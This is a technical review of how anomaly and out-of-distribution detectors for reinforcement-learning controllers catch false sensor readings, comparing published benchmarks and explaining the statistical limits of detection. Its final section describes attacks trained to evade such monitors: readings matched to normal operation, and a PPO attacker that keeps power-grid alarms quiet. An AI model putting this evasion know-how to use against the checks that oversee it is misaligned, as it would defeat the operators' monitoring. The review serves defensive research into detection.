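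Familiar false readings are a more basic problem. If the plant is at −4 and the sensor reports 2, all five critics output about −5, although the value of the true state is −20. The average squared error of a group of critics is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Q_i - Q)^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Q_i-\bar Q)^2}_{\text{disagreement}} + \underbrace{(\bar Q - Q)^2}_{\text{shared error}},$$

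where $Q$ is the correct value and $\bar Q$ is the critics' average. Here the disagreement is 0.02 and the shared error is 225. Adding more critics would not help, because they would all receive the same false reading.

### Tests of disagreement from 2020 to 2022

*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) introduced UBOOD, an alarm based on the uncertainty of a value network. One version used a network with ten outputs that shared their earlier layers, and took the variance of these outputs as the score. A variant added a fixed random network to make the outputs more diverse. Another version used concrete dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a single network at learned rates, and measured how much the network's output varied over 40 or 80 calculations.

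They tested these methods on a grid-world task and a simulated lunar lander. After training, they moved the start and goal positions in the grid and the landing pad in the lander task. The table shows F1 scores over several sizes of change:

| Method | Grid world | Lunar lander |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble versions | 0.674 to 0.958 | Up to 0.903 |
| Concrete dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

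The ensembles scored higher as the changes grew, but concrete dropout did not. As training continued, the difference between uncertainty in the original and modified grid worlds grew for the ensembles but not for the dropout network. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that dropout may produce less diverse predictions and leave each network with less capacity.

The lowest ensemble F1 score is weaker than it looks, because an alarm that flags every sample would score 0.667 if half the samples were unfamiliar. The threshold, one standard deviation above the average uncertainty, could also cause many false alarms. If the uncertainty of normal samples follows a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of them would exceed it.

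Sedlmeier and colleagues changed the task rather than falsifying the readings. But a lander given a false pad position would receive the same input as one whose pad really was there, so their result is relevant to false readings that look unfamiliar, though not to those that look normal.

The ensemble's advantage was less consistent in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro changed properties such as gravity, mass and length in two balancing tasks. In CartPole, a cart must keep a pole upright, and in Pendulum, a motor must swing a pole up and hold it there. They also tested DropConnect, which randomly switches off individual network weights rather than whole units.

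| Method | Best AUROC on CartPole | Best AUROC on Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.993 | 0.619 |
| Dropout | 0.780 | 0.727 |
| DropConnect | 0.992 | 0.726 |

These are the best scores across different modifications, so they overstate how well each method would do on a typical modification. The benchmark also includes the video game Pong with noisy, blurred or pixelated images, which is closer to a sensor fault. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro judged ensembles the best method overall, partly because the ensembles' scores varied least between trials.

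An ensemble can also damage the controller. *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022) compared two signals in PPO controllers. Value uncertainty is the standard deviation of several critics' outputs, and policy uncertainty is how much several actors disagree. The tests used four simulated robots with altered physics and four Atari games with levels the controllers had not reached.

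Bykovets and colleagues trained ensembles of four actors and four critics, which learned poorly. The ensembles earned an average reward of 989 on the four-legged Ant robot, compared with 5,190 for an ordinary PPO controller. The researchers suggest that sharing training data caused the problem. PPO is designed to learn from its current controller's own actions, but each actor in the ensemble also learned from the others' actions.

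The AUROC for the ensemble's value uncertainty ranged from 0.17 on Ant to 0.97 on a two-legged walker. A score of 0.17 means the critics usually disagreed more about normal states than about unfamiliar ones. The 0.97 is misleading because the walker's controller had failed to learn and its normal data varied very little.

Masksembles, which uses a fixed set of overlapping subnetworks within one larger network, worked better. On Ant, the controller scored 4,885 and value uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.82. However, value uncertainty was high at the start of each episode, when the robot was still above the floor, so an alarm with a fixed threshold could go off then even in normal episodes.

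Bykovets and colleagues also added random noise to the readings while searching for good training settings. The noise was up to twice the normal standard deviation of each entry, and they considered it easier to detect than altered physics. With some settings, ensembles detected the noise well even though they controlled the robots poorly.

### What researchers have tested since 2025

*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) still uses disagreement between critics, measured as the variance of an ensemble, to identify unfamiliar conditions. Its theoretical appendix equates this variance with squared prediction error, but error relative to the correct value also includes any error the critics share. A false reading that looks familiar produces this shared error, which the variance does not measure. According to the appendix,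 the variance alone also cannot distinguish random variation from a real change in conditions.

Recent comparisons have concentrated on signals other than the critic. In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) used the benchmark *OOD-RL-Bench* to compare 15 detectors in six environments. The detector families they list include ensembles but no critics, and their ensemble measures disagreement between predictions of the next state, not between value estimates.

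In their results, eight of the 15 detectors also appeared to detect a fault in completely clean runs, because their scores changed over the course of an episode. Tests of critic-based alarms could be misled in the same way, since the disagreement on Ant was high at the start of an episode.

### Can critics detect altered transitions?

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* that value uncertainty misses changes in how one state leads to the next. Critics evaluate one reading at a time, so if a sensor freezes at 4, their value estimates for that reading can all have low uncertainty, even though the controller's actions should have changed it.

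This is a strong objection to alarms based on disagreement. It applies less to TD errors, which can reveal such a freeze because they compare successive estimates. TD errors still miss an altered transition if the false reading has the value the critic expected.

The experimental evidence for the objection is weaker than the argument. Prashant and colleagues tested UBOOD on two kinds of unfamiliar condition:

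| Task | AUROC for rarely visited states | AUROC for changed physics |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.850 | 0.583 |
| Ant | 0.877 | 0.376 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.614 |
| CartPole | 0.755 | 0.669 |

UBOOD was much worse at detecting changed physics, as the objection predicts. But this comparison used the dropout version, which had already performed poorly in Sedlmeier and colleagues' tests, so the results don't show how well separate critics would do. The same study also tested random changes to the controller's actions, but not with UBOOD, which the researchers considered unsuitable for that purpose.

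If the critics disagree but the latest transition is normal, Prashant and colleagues count the situation as normal. They acknowledge that the disagreement may come from unfamiliar states that the controller could reach later. An operator might want an early warning of those states, but under their definition that warning would be a false alarm.

### Do critics respond to the corruption that matters?

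One argument for critic-based alarms is that they would respond mainly to corruption that affects the task. An accurate critic's output depends only on the parts of the observation that affect future reward. If only the background of a camera image changes, the critic's output should stay the same, while a detector that checks the whole image might raise an alarm.

However, a change in estimated reward does not reliably indicate harm. If the plant in the worked example has just moved from 6 to 3, the TD error is −72 for the harmless false reading of 9 and 0 for the harmful false reading of −3. Disagreement could rank the two readings wrongly in the same way, because 9 is outside the training range and −3 is inside it. Real critics may also respond to irrelevant inputs, as the SAC walking controllers relied on a sensor they hardly needed.

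The nearest published support comes from Sedlmeier and colleagues, who found that the ensemble's uncertainty rose as the controller's return fell. But both changed as the researchers made the task less familiar, so a detector that measured only unfamiliarity, not reward, could have shown the same relationship. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro's results can't show whether alarms respond to unfamiliarity or to falling return either, because they selected modifications that made the controller fail. Their benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the alarms would also go off during harmless changes.

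Bykovets and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt that critics have a special advantage. With Masksembles, value uncertainty and policy uncertainty both had an average AUROC of 0.77 over the eight tasks, so disagreement between actors was about as informative as disagreement between critics. However, the researchers didn't separate harmful changes from harmless ones. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would compare false readings with equally large errors, some harmful and some harmless, and measure how often each kind set off the alarm.

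## Alarms built on readings, actions and transitions

An alarm can work without a critic by comparing the readings with those from normal operation, or by checking whether each new reading follows from the previous one and the action taken in between. This kind of alarm also needs no reward and works with any controller.

We can compare the methods on the plant from the worked example. Its state is a single number, and at each step the controller moves it by −0.5 times the reading. Suppose the clean data cover positions from −5 to 5 evenly.

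### Single readings

The simplest monitors score each reading by how far it lies from the clean data. The Mahalanobis distance uses the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the clean readings:

$$z_t = (x_t-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(x_t-\mu).$$

For a single number, this is the square of how many standard deviations the number is from the mean. The clean positions have a mean of 0 and a variance of 8.3, so a reading of 40 scores 192 and a reading of 4 scores 1.9.

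With several sensors, the covariance also reflects how the readings normally vary together. Suppose a vehicle slows down as it approaches its target, so its distance and speed have a correlation of 0.9. If both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, the score is 2.4. If the speed is 1.5 standard deviations above average and the distance 1.5 below, the score is 45, although each value is ordinary on its own.

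The method works best when the clean data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If a plant's normal positions cluster around −4 and 4, the mean is 0, so a reading of 0 gets the lowest possible score even though it never occurs. Kernel density estimation avoids this problem. It places a small bump $K_h$ of width $h$ on each of the $n$ clean readings $c_1, \dots, c_n$ and averages the heights of the bumps at the new reading:

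$$z_t = -\log\frac{K_h(x_t-c_1)+\dots+K_h(x_t-c_n)}{n}.$$

The score is high when few clean readings lie near the new one. If each reading contains many quantities, even clean readings lie far apart, which makes their density hard to estimate. Mittag and colleagues compared 15 detectors and measured an AUROC of 0.82 for this method on a lunar lander with 8 quantities per reading, but only 0.67 on a humanoid robot with 45. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.75 on the lander to 0.96 on the humanoid.

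An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses a reading and then reconstructs it. After training on clean data, it should reconstruct unfamiliar readings poorly, so the monitor uses the squared reconstruction error as its score. Some false readings still get a low error. If a vehicle's speed is always half its distance in the training data, the network can compress both into one number. It might then reproduce a distance of 40 m and a speed of 20 m/s almost perfectly, although neither value occurred in training.

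Given one reading at a time, all three methods miss a sensor that sticks at 4, because 4 is an ordinary position. They also miss delayed readings, because each was correct a moment earlier. On the lunar lander with delayed readings, their AUROCs were 0.504 to 0.509, about chance.

### Statistics over a window

A monitor can detect some stuck sensors by analysing several successive readings together. Nasvytis and colleagues introduced one such detector, DEXTER, in 2024. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) explains how DEXTER works and proposes a much simpler alternative.

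DEXTER takes the latest readings of one quantity (ten in the tests) and calculates 794 statistics from them, including the median, the correlation between successive values and the frequency spectrum. An isolation forest turns these statistics into an anomaly score. The forest splits clean data repeatedly at random thresholds, and a point that ends up alone after few splits counts as unusual. DEXTER trains one forest for each quantity and averages their scores.

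DEEDEE keeps the forests but uses only two statistics. One is the mean of the window, and the other is the similarity between the last reading $x_w$ and the earlier ones:

$$k = s\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{w-1}(x_w-x_i)^2\Big).$$

For example, in a window of four readings with $s = 1.5$ and $\sigma^2 = 10$, a normal approach of 4.3, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.5 has a mean of 2 and a similarity of about 0.3. Four readings stuck at 2 have the same mean, but their similarity is 1.5, the highest possible value. The forest can detect this unusual combination. If the sensor sticks at 0, however, both statistics are the same as for a plant at rest.

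Both statistics also miss delayed readings, because a window of them is a normal window from a few steps earlier. DEXTER's 794 statistics didn't help either, since its AUROC on the lander with delayed readings was 0.508, about the same as chance.

DEEDEE, the simpler method, takes much less computing time. On 45 episodes of a simulated robot arm, it trained in about 2 seconds, while DEXTER took 20 minutes. DEXTER can also be too slow to use. Mittag and colleagues found that it took 4 to 117 milliseconds to score each step, depending on the task, but a controller that acts 20 times a second has only 50 milliseconds for everything it does in each step.

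The next table gives average AUROCs calculated from Aljaafari and colleagues' individual results. PEDM is a detector that predicts the next reading.

| Test | DEEDEE | DEXTER | PEDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the readings (12 cases) | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Noise added to the state and the action before the plant moves (12 cases) | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Altered actions, masses or forces (20 cases) | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

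The noise in the first two rows was correlated from one step to the next. DEEDEE did better than DEXTER on average in these tests, but it scored lower in 12 of the 20 cases with altered actions, masses or forces. Tuning also gave it an advantage, because Aljaafari and colleagues chose $\sigma$ using 100 additional episodes. The results still suggest that most of DEXTER's statistics add little for faults of this kind.

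### Predicting the next reading

A frozen reading is suspicious because the controller's actions should have changed it. To check this, a monitor needs a forward model, which predicts the next reading from the current reading and action.

PEDM, which Haider and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains several neural networks for this purpose. Each network outputs a probability distribution over the next reading. The monitor draws $K$ samples from each of the $M$ networks and measures how close the best sample comes to the actual reading:

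$$z_t = \min_{m,k}\,\big\lVert s_{t+1} - \hat s^{(m,k)}_{t+1}\big\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the sensor in the worked example sticks at 4. The action is −2, so the next reading should be 2. If the networks predict 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best of 50 samples is still about 1.8 away from 4, and the score is about 3.2. If the plant is noisy and the standard deviation is 1, at least one sample will usually be within 0.3 of 4. The score is then below 0.1, so the frozen reading looks normal. Using the best sample prevents false alarms when an action can have several outcomes, but it makes the detector less sensitive in a noisy plant.

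Some monitors instead measure how much the networks' predictions disagree. They never compare the predictions with the actual next reading, so they can miss the freeze even in a plant without noise. All the networks would correctly predict 2, so the disagreement score would be low.

A forward model has trouble with delayed readings too. If each action $a_t$ simply adds to the position and the reading is $\tau$ steps old, the reading changes by $a_{t-\tau}$ while the model expects a change of $a_t$. The prediction error is therefore

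$$a_{t-\tau} - a_t.$$

The error is zero whenever the two actions are equal, so it would not reveal the delay in a vehicle moving at constant speed. In the lander, Mittag and colleagues found that a single forward model detected delayed readings with an AUROC of 0.69, which is better than the window statistics but still poor.

### What a guaranteed detection rate assumes

Prashant and colleagues developed a detector with a guaranteed detection rate. It uses five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct a new reading using the previous one. If a transition was rare in training, the reconstruction error should be large.

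The detector works as follows:

1. After training, the five networks reconstruct further clean transitions, and the detector sorts all their errors from smallest to largest.
2. The user chooses a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The threshold is the error that lies a fraction $\delta$ of the way up the list.
3. In use, the alarm goes off if none of the five errors is below the threshold.

Prashant and colleagues state that this guarantees a detection rate of $1-\delta$. With $\delta = 0.05$, the threshold is so low that 95% of clean errors exceed it. A single network would therefore flag at least 95% of corrupted transitions if their errors tend to be at least as large as clean ones. This condition can't be checked during calibration, which uses only clean data.

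Even when the condition holds, the guarantee may be useless. After a constant bias sets in, the transitions can look exactly like clean ones. A single network then meets the guarantee by flagging 95% of corrupted transitions, but it also flags 95% of clean ones.

Requiring all five networks to agree reduces false alarms but can also reduce detections. If the networks' errors were independent, the alarm would go off on $0.95^5$, or 77%, of clean transitions and would detect only 77% of biased ones, which is less than the guaranteed rate. The guarantee for one network therefore doesn't automatically extend to five. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false positives, and they chose five networks to reduce them.

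The guarantee also requires the clean calibration data to represent normal operation. A heavier load or stronger wind could change the normal errors and make the old threshold wrong.

In tests on four simulated tasks, the detector's AUROC for altered physics and disturbed actions ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM and 0.66 to 0.71 for DEXTER. These results are evidence that the reconstruction error is a useful score, but AUROC doesn't test the guarantee, which concerns a single threshold. The tests also didn't include false readings.

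### Running sums

Any of these scores can feed a cumulative sum like the one in the drone comparison, which adds up deviations from the normal average. This method is suited to detecting small but lasting changes. With a slack of 0.5 standard deviations and an alarm threshold of 5, a single outlier of four standard deviations adds 3.5 to the sum. If the following values are average, the sum returns to zero after seven steps without triggering an alarm.

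The method needs an average that stays stable during normal operation. A lander's height falls during every flight, so a sum of deviations from one fixed average can grow even when nothing is wrong.

In Mittag and colleagues' comparison, adding a cumulative sum to DEXTER slightly lowered the average AUROC, from 0.905 to 0.900, and raised the detection delay from 46 to 132 steps. The sum did improve the AUROC on three of the six tasks.

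Averaging over a short, fixed window worked better. For one forward-and-backward model with medium-sized faults, averaging the last 20 scores raised the AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 and added only four steps of delay.

### Unusual actions

A monitor could also look for actions that the controller rarely takes. Mittag and colleagues tested a version that applies the Mahalanobis distance to the reading and the action together. Its AUROC of 0.862 ranked tenth among the 15 detectors. Combining it with a transition model worked no better than using the transition model alone.

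Such an alarm is most useful when a fault or attack changes the action itself, because if only the reading is false, the action still suits the reported position, as in the earlier examples.

Another possible signal is the entropy of the controller's choice, which measures how undecided it is:

$$H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid o_t)\log \pi(a \mid o_t).$$

With four possible actions, the entropy $H$ is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has probability 97% and the others 1% each. A familiar false reading usually produces a confident choice, so the entropy stays low. DDPG's actor outputs a single action, so this signal isn't available.

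### A comparison on nine faults

In July 2026, Mittag and colleagues published *OOD-RL-Bench*, which compares eight detectors under the same conditions. The controller is a deep Q-network that lands a simulated spacecraft and has fully learned the task. Each detector learned normal behaviour from 30 clean flights of up to 500 steps. The benchmark then tests the detectors on nine faults, each starting at step 166, with 20 flights per fault.

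Five of the faults affect the readings: noise, dropout, delay, shuffling and a "regime switch". Shuffling rearranges the values of some quantities over time, and the regime switch suddenly shifts all the readings and makes them more variable. The other four faults affect the plant. One makes an engine command stick, and the other three change how far the spacecraft moves at each step: suddenly, gradually, or only when the main engine fires.

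The table gives averages over the nine faults. The flight ends 334 steps after the fault starts, so a detector that never raises an alarm counts as having a delay of 334.

| Detector | Average AUROC | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | 0.874 | 271.9 |
| Window statistics | 0.839 | 49.2 |
| Kernel density | 0.730 | 163.1 |
| Disagreement between forward models | 0.720 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130.3 |
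| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 261.6 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 145.5 |

Lyapunov divergence measures how quickly two initially similar stretches of a flight move apart. It was barely better than chance, and the cumulative sum was no better than chance.

PEDM had the highest AUROC but also the longest delay. Its alarm threshold was the highest score from a set of clean transitions, so most scores under corruption stayed below it even when they were higher than normal. The other detectors used a high percentile of the clean scores, which makes the delays hard to compare. A short delay also doesn't always indicate a good detector. When the fault depended on the main engine, the cumulative sum raised the earliest alarms, but its AUROC was only 0.470.

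The results also differed greatly between faults:

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Its delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Dropout | Window statistics | 0.998 | 0.9 |
| Shuffled readings | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0.0 |
| Regime switch | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 322.8 |
| Stuck engine command | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 |
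| Larger movements | PEDM | 0.927 | 297.3 |
| Altered movements under the main engine | PEDM | 0.636 | 334.0 |
| Gradually larger movements | PEDM | 0.869 | 326.1 |

The four faults with nearly perfect scores all turn readings into sudden outliers or break their normal pattern. None of the nine faults is a frozen sensor, a slow drift or a constant bias without added variation. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about detecting the kind of spoofing in the drone experiment, which began as a drift and ended with a frozen position.

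The researchers also added the five reading faults to recordings of clean flights, so the controller never acted on the false readings. This can make detection look too easy. Suppose the plant in the worked example is at 3 and the controller outputs −1.5. If someone later changes the recorded reading to −3, the recording pairs −3 with −1.5, although the controller always responds to −3 with +1.5. A detector that uses both the reading and the action could catch this mismatch, which wouldn't exist if the fault had occurred during the flight.

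The same choice can also make detection look harder than it is. A controller that acts on false readings may drive the plant into unfamiliar states, where the readings can become easier to flag. For example, with a long enough delay, the vehicle from the earlier section swings past its target by growing amounts, and a recording of a clean flight doesn't contain those swings.

The benchmark could also test an alarm based on the deep Q-network's value estimates, which none of the eight detectors uses. Users can add a detector by writing one function to fit it to clean flights and another to score new flights.

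### A model that runs backwards

Mittag and colleagues then tested a new detector, called ACTI, which combines a forward model with a model that runs backwards in time. The idea comes from physics, where fluctuation theorems compare the probability of a sequence of events with that of its reverse. The forward model $q_f$ gives the probability of the next state, and the reverse model $q_r$ gives the probability of the previous one:

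$$i_t = \log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) - \log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t).$$

Some normal transitions are hard to predict. If they are equally hard to predict in both directions, the subtraction should cancel out that difficulty and leave a clearer sign of a fault. ACTI then measures how many standard deviations $i_t$ lies from its clean average at the same time step and averages this distance over the last 20 steps.

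The researchers trained ten controllers for each of six tasks. Their main comparison used the four faults they could adjust reliably in every task: noise, dropout, the regime switch and stuck actuators. ACTI had the highest average AUROC, at 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. The difference was larger for the weakest faults, where ACTI scored 0.923 and PEDM 0.827.

This success didn't depend on the reverse model. A version with only the forward model had an AUROC 0.002 higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also raised alarms 2.2 steps earlier and had a significantly better AUPRC, which combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of corrupted steps caught. Mittag and colleagues therefore recommend the forward-only version.

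They traced the improvement to simpler choices. Averaging over 20 steps added 0.040 to the AUROC, using the action as an input added 0.010, and comparing each score with the clean average for the same time step added 0.009. ACTI took about 1.7 microseconds per step, compared with 222 for PEDM.

The average of 0.958 doesn't apply to harder faults such as delayed readings, which weren't part of the main comparison. ACTI's AUROC for them on the lander was only about 0.68. The noise, dropout and regime-switch tests also have the same weakness as *OOD-RL-Bench*, because they used edited recordings.

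### How evaluations mislead

A detector whose score drifts during clean flights can have a high AUROC even if it doesn't respond to the fault.

This happened with Lyapunov divergence in *OOD-RL-Bench*. Its AUROC was 0.901 when the researchers compared later steps with earlier ones, but 0.539 when they compared corrupted and clean flights at the same time steps. It still scored 0.812 on completely clean flights with an invented fault time. PEDM's AUROC fell less with the better comparison, from 0.935 to 0.874.

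The error can also exaggerate the benefit of a design choice. In a pilot study with one controller per task and comparisons within each episode, using the action as an input seemed to improve the AUROC by 0.09. With clean flights as the comparison and ten controllers per task, the improvement was 0.01.

Aljaafari and colleagues labelled steps before the noise began as clean and later steps as corrupted, so score drift could have influenced their results. DEXTER didn't show this drift in Mittag and colleagues' clean-run test, but that test didn't include DEEDEE.

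Episode length can cause an even larger error. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which attempts by robots following written instructions would fail, rather than detect sensor faults. Successful attempts ended as soon as the robot finished its task, while failed ones continued to the time limit. The median length was 13 planning steps for successes and 28 for failures, and length alone separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000.

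Many detectors use the highest score in an episode, which tends to be higher in longer episodes. A random score with a 5% chance of passing a threshold at each step will pass it at least once in 49% of 13-step episodes and 76% of 28-step episodes. Li and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.836 to 1.000 for four detectors when they used whole episodes. When they used only the first five planning steps, which every episode reached, the AUROCs fell to between 0.444 and 0.629, and none was clearly different from chance.

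Results from the first five steps don't show whether a detector works later in an episode, so Li and colleagues also compared attempts that were still running at the same step. This removes the effect of attempt length, but the successful attempts still running at late steps are the slow ones.

The same problem could arise with corrupted readings. A drone that never reaches its goal may fly until the time limit, and one that crashes may stop early. A score based on the whole flight could then partly measure how long the flight lasted.

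The size of the fault also affects detection. For larger movements in the lander, PEDM's AUROC rose from 0.608 at the weakest setting to 0.927 at the strongest. A researcher who chose the fault size after seeing the results could make the same detector look poor or excellent. Mittag and colleagues avoided this in their ACTI study by choosing the fault sizes before running any detectors.

### What false alarms cost

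If a detector wrongly raises an alarm on 1% of clean steps and the controller acts 10 times a second, the number of false alarms per hour is

$$0.01 \times 10 \times 3600 = 360.$$

That is one false alarm every 10 seconds on average. If a drone responded to each alarm by hovering for 10 seconds, it would spend about half its time hovering. If a real fault occurred once in 1,000 hours of flight, there would be 360,000 false alarms for every real fault, and an operator would soon ignore all alarms.

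The detectors in the ACTI study had even higher false-alarm rates. Most of their thresholds allowed alarms on about 5% of clean steps, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour at the same speed. A short detection delay at such a threshold may also be partly luck. PEDM raised its first alarm an average of 12.5 steps after the fault began, but a detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would take only about 20 on average.

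To limit false alarms to one an hour at 10 steps a second, a detector can flag only one clean step in 36,000. Choosing a threshold that achieves this rate requires many hours of clean data. The 30 clean flights in *OOD-RL-Bench* contain at most 15,000 steps, or 25 minutes at this speed, which is too little to set the threshold.

Requiring three alarms in a row would reduce false alarms and add only two steps of delay, but the reduction is usually smaller than it would be if successive scores were independent. If 1% of clean steps raised an alarm independently of each other, three in a row would occur only about once in 28 hours. But neighbouring DEEDEE windows share nine of their ten readings, so one unusual but uncorrupted reading can raise several alarms in a row.

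## False readings that the controller's own data cannot reveal

Once a constant bias has set in, the plant in the worked example produces the same readings and actions as a healthy plant that started from a different position. So no alarm that uses only these readings and actions can tell the two apart. Probability theory gives a general limit on how well such an alarm can work.

### A ceiling on the detection rate

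Suppose a monitor records every reading and every action of a flight, in order. Let $P$ be the probability distribution of these records in normal operation, and $Q$ their distribution under corruption. Any alarm goes off for some set $A$ of possible records, so its false-alarm rate is $P(A)$ and its detection rate is $Q(A)$. By definition, these two rates can differ by no more than the total variation distance $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$ between $P$ and $Q$:

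$$Q(A) \le P(A) + D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q).$$

If the two distributions are identical, the distance is zero. An alarm that goes off on 3% of clean flights then also goes off on 3% of corrupted ones, and the detector's AUROC is 0.5. The limit applies to critics, forward models and running sums because each calculates its score from the record. A larger network or more training data would not help, since the limit holds even for someone who knows both distributions exactly.

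False readings are undetectable from the controller's own data only if the joint distribution of all readings and actions is the same as it would be with true readings. A frozen reading can have an ordinary value at every step and still be detectable, because it doesn't change with the controller's actions as a true reading would.

When the distributions differ slightly, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is easier to work with. It is the average of $\ln(P/Q)$ over normal records, measured in nats, and the contributions of successive steps add up. Pinsker's inequality turns it into a limit on the distance:

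$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

Suppose the corruption contributes 0.001 nats per step. After 100 steps, the divergence is 0.1 nats and the distance is at most $\sqrt{0.05} = 0.224$. An alarm with 5% false alarms can therefore catch at most about 27% of cases. The ceiling rises with time:

| Steps | Divergence in nats | Largest possible distance | Highest possible detection rate at 5% false alarms |
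|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.224 | 27% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 0.447 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.707 | 76% |
| 2,000 | 2 | 1 | 100% |

A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 100 seconds to reach the number of steps in the last row, and a vehicle could have stopped in the wrong place long before then. If the divergence is exactly zero, collecting more data doesn't help reveal the false readings.

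These figures are ceilings, and a real alarm may do much worse. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, use a tighter limit from information theory. With false-alarm rate $\alpha$ and miss rate $\beta$, it is

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\beta} + (1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta} \;\le\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

For 0.1 nats and 5% false alarms, this lowers the highest possible detection rate from 27% to 21%.

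### Attacks that imitate normal operation

An attacker who wants to avoid detection has a reason to keep the divergence small. Franzmeyer and colleagues use a one-step task to show that doing so makes the attack less damaging. The controller starts in state A in a third of episodes and in state B in the rest. If the false readings always swap the two states, the controller's expected return falls from 1 to 0. But the controller then reads A in two thirds of episodes, which a monitor can detect over many episodes. If the readings instead misreport every A but only half of the Bs, A still appears in a third of episodes. No test on the readings can detect this attack, but the expected return falls only to 1/6.

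The researchers also tested matched readings on four simulated tasks. Their detector combined PEDM with a cumulative sum, and they set its threshold to flag about 3% of clean episodes.

| Task | Reward, clean | Reward, matched false readings | Episodes flagged, clean | Episodes flagged, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −189 | −1,205 | 3.2% | 3.0% |
| CartPole | 500 | 30 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
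| HalfCheetah | 2,595 | 6 | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958 | 679 | 2.8% | 3.1% |

The same detector flagged 96% to 100% of episodes under a strong attack that wasn't designed to look normal. The equal rates in the table follow from the theorem, so they mainly confirm that the readings matched. The rewards are more informative, because the theorem doesn't determine how much damage a matched attack can do. The damage was severe on three tasks, but on Hopper the reward fell by only 29%.

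The conditions favoured the attacker, who controlled all the readings from the first step and knew how the plant moves. An attack that starts later must also switch from true readings to false ones, and that change can leave a trace, as the sensor bias in the worked example did when it began.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attacks that only approximately matched normal operation, and the detector flagged between 0% and 4% of those episodes. They had tuned the permitted divergence to this detector's sensitivity, so another detector might do better. On HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of the clean episodes but none of the attacked ones, so the two distributions must have differed in a way that did not trigger the alarm.

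Ten people watched short videos of two of the tasks. They judged 34% of the clean videos suspicious, 32% of those with approximately matched readings, and more than 80% of those with conventional attacks. The group was too small to show that people can't detect approximately matched readings at all.

### An attack on power-grid frequency control

An attack that evades the usual alarms may still be detectable. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Undetectable Attacks against Automatic Generation Control*, Shereen, Kazari and Dán studied the control loop that adjusts generators to keep a power grid near its nominal frequency. They simulated a 60 Hz grid with three connected areas and used PPO to train an attacker that falsifies measurements.

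The attacker tried to disturb the frequency without triggering two standard alarms. One monitors the area control error, a weighted sum of the deviations in frequency and in power flow between areas. The other uses an unknown input observer, which estimates the grid's state from a mathematical model and compares the measurements with that estimate. With thresholds that allowed one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, or about one every 2.3 days, the observer-based alarm caught 28% of these attacks and the control-error alarm caught 1%.

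The researchers then gave two neural networks the measurements and both alarm signals:

| Detector | AUROC for the attack designed to evade both alarms |
|---|---|
| Area control error | 0.539 |
| Unknown input observer | 0.561 |
| Autoencoder trained on clean data | 0.775 |
| Network trained on labelled attacks | 0.9995 |

The last result shows that the data still contained clear evidence of the attack, since an AUROC of 0.9995 is possible only if the total variation distance is at least 0.97. The two standard alarms missed the attack because each reduces the data to a single number that the attacker had learned to keep low. However, the best network had trained on examples of the same attacks, and Shereen and colleagues caution that such detectors usually do worse on new attacks.

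Avoiding the alarms also limited the damage. The largest frequency deviation in each episode averaged 0.24 Hz, compared with 0.14 Hz without an attack and 0.79 Hz when the attacker did not try to avoid detection.

In another test, the operator and the attacker both used a grid model whose parameters were inaccurate. The AUROC of the control-error alarm fell to 0.05. A score that far below 0.5 means the attacked episodes nearly always had *lower* control errors than the clean ones. The researchers describe the attacks as completely undetectable by most of the detectors, but an alarm for unusually low errors would have an AUROC of 0.95, at least until the attacker adapted to it.

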